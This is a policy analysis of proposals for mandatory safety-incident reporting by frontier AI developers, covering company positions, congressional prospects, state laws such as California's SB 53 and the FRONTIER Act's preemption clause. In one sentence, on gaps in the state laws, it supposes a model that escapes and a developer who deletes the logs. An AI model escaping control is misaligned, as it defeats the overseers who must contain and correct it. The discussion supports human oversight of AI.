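In a June 2026 paper, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI called for binding rules, including a national safety framework, independent audits and mandatory pre-release testing of the most powerful models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department. In The Decoder's view, the proposal reflects both real safety concerns and business interests, because large companies can afford such reviews more easily and the rules might shut out cheaper Chinese models.

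The testing requirement would have limited force. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the office could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the office missed its deadline. The requirement's effect would therefore depend heavily on how many skilled staff the office had.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has urged Congress to require developers to disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risk before a release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. He was not endorsing any of the bills above, and public disclosure before a release is different from a confidential report after an accident. Anthropic also welcomed the voluntary June order as "an important step". These statements suggest that Anthropic supports some mandatory rules, but they do not show which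 reporting system it would accept.

*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two large trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the June draft that the FRONTIER Act came from. That draft would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years. The groups may have valued that protection more than the federal duties that came with it. If so, they might not support Trahan's redraft, which would reportedly override only state AI laws that are less strict than the federal one.

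None of these positions is a concession that the President can act alone. A company can want Congress to require reports and still believe that the Defense Production Act (DPA) does not.

### What the Democratic majorities have announced

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 of 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats and allied outside groups have signaled that their oversight agenda will include AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. But they have not agreed on a bill or on who should handle one. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose the idea because they would lose some of their authority.

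Congressional committees can investigate without a new statute. From January they could subpoena a developer's incident records as long as the inquiry serves a legitimate legislative purpose, such as deciding whether to pass a reporting law. This would avoid the argument over section 705, because Congress would be using its own power. But a subpoena is a poor substitute for a standing duty to report, because a committee has to know what to ask for.

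Passing a law would be harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. If President Trump vetoed the bill, Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans to override him, assuming every member voted.

Some Republicans are interested. Moran co-chairs a new bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen House members and plans to help write AI bills. The caucus has not committed to mandatory reporting.

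### Why state laws do not solve the problem

*The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) explains that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of the most capable models to report certain safety incidents to state authorities. California gives developers 15 days for most incidents, and New York gives them 72 hours.

These state laws avoid several of the objections to the 2023 order. Elected legislatures passed them, not an executive acting alone. States also have a general power to protect public safety, so they can require a test for biological weapons without connecting it to defense production or finding support in an old federal statute. A new president cannot revoke state laws by executive order.

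But a state cannot give the President a power that Congress has withheld. The state laws make companies report to state officials, who might not share what they learn with the federal government. These laws could even make a federal demand under section 705 slightly harder to defend, because a developer could argue that California already has the data.

The state laws also have practical gaps. LaRoche notes that they require a report but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the company must keep. If a developer deleted the logs that showed why its model escaped, the state might learn of the accident but not its cause.

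The FRONTIER Act would largely replace these laws. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the bill's preemption clause, which overrides conflicting state law, is aimed at statutes such as the three above. The clause has no delayed start, but Commerce would have 180 days to set up its own reporting system. Unless Congress changed the timing, developers might have no duty to report incidents to state or federal government for up to six months. A state could argue that its existing law survives because the clause bars only "new substantive obligations", but that reading would conflict with the sponsor's explanation.
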